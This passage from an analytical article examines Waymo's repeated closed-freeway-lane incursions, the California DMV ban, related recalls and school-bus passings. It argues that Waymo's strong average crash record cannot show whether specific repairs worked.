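California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its ban on the cars' behaviour, and linked the autumn events to those of 18 May. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* cited "recurring incursions" into places where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. A second incident, in which a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, also contributed to the ban.

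The cause is harder to establish. Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn fault as failing to recognise and avoid closed lanes. A car can fail to recognise a closed lane for many reasons, such as a hidden sign, widely spaced cones or a map that doesn't show the closure, so the cause may be different even though the description resembles part of the June diagnosis. The autumn events also involved Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Without a breakdown by generation, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11 events involved cars that had received the June repair.

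It is therefore too early to conclude that Waymo misdiagnosed the spring events. But there is good reason to doubt its decision to return to freeways, which relied on the broader claim that the cars could handle closures well enough to drive there without a person. The autumn events count against that claim whether their cause was old or new. They are stronger evidence that a repair failed than the January school-bus event, where the outcome also depended on a human assistant's mistake.

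The update of 6 November is also hard to judge. Wilkins quotes its purpose as being to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that it was meant at least partly to keep cars away from closures. Three cars entered a closure three days later. This shows that the update left a serious gap, but not how many entries it prevented.

Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. They had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This narrowed the operational design domain, as the factory team did when it closed the aisle beside the leaking machine. Narrowing the domain removes the immediate danger without requiring a correct diagnosis, but the fault will still be there when the cars return. California will keep its ban until Waymo shows that it has taken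 effective corrective action.

Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. A spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins, called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The second recall filed that day concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished that repair on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

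### A good average and an unrepaired hazard

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo counts more than 200 million driverless miles in total. If the comparison covers most of that distance, chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

However, the crash record provides almost no information about the two faults. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 200 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 10, a 95% reduction. If a Waymo car had also hit a child beside a school bus, the reduction would still have been 94.5%. The closed-lane events and the passings that Waymo linked to the autumn fault did not affect the crash record because none of them caused a collision.

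A parent in Austin and a rider choosing between a Waymo and a human driver can therefore draw different conclusions from equally sound evidence. The average over all trips is a reasonable guide for the rider, but the parent needs to know how often the cars pass a stopped bus, and a road worker needs to know how often they enter a closed lane. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, so Waymo's cars may well obey this law more often than people do. But that wouldn't excuse the August release, which made the cars worse around school buses.

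Philip Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when luck prevents harm, which applies directly to Waymo's defence that nobody was hurt. When a car passes a stopped school bus, safety depends partly on its sensors and partly on no child stepping out too late for it to brake. Waymo notes that its collision-avoidance sensors kept working throughout, which lowers the risk but can't shorten the distance a moving car needs to stop. Koopman uses the January event as an example of human assistance going wrong, which a change to the car's priorities can't prevent.

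His broader criticism is that an operator can't make a system safe by fixing one surprise after another if rare situations make up much of the risk. The freeway sequence gives this some support, since Waymo dealt first with missed ramp signs, then with cones and competing hazards, and still had more closed-lane events. But school buses and roadworks aren't rare, and Waymo's designers had already written software for both. These faults mainly show that a team can fix its handling of a familiar hazard too narrowly, or break it again by changing something else.

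More driving will improve Waymo's estimate of its overall crash rate, but it won't show whether either repair worked. To show that, Waymo would have to publish, for each software version, how many stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes its cars encountered, and how many of those buses they passed and lanes they entered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of school-bus encounters. California could reasonably ask for the equivalent freeway figures, and for results from staged closures, before it lifts the ban.
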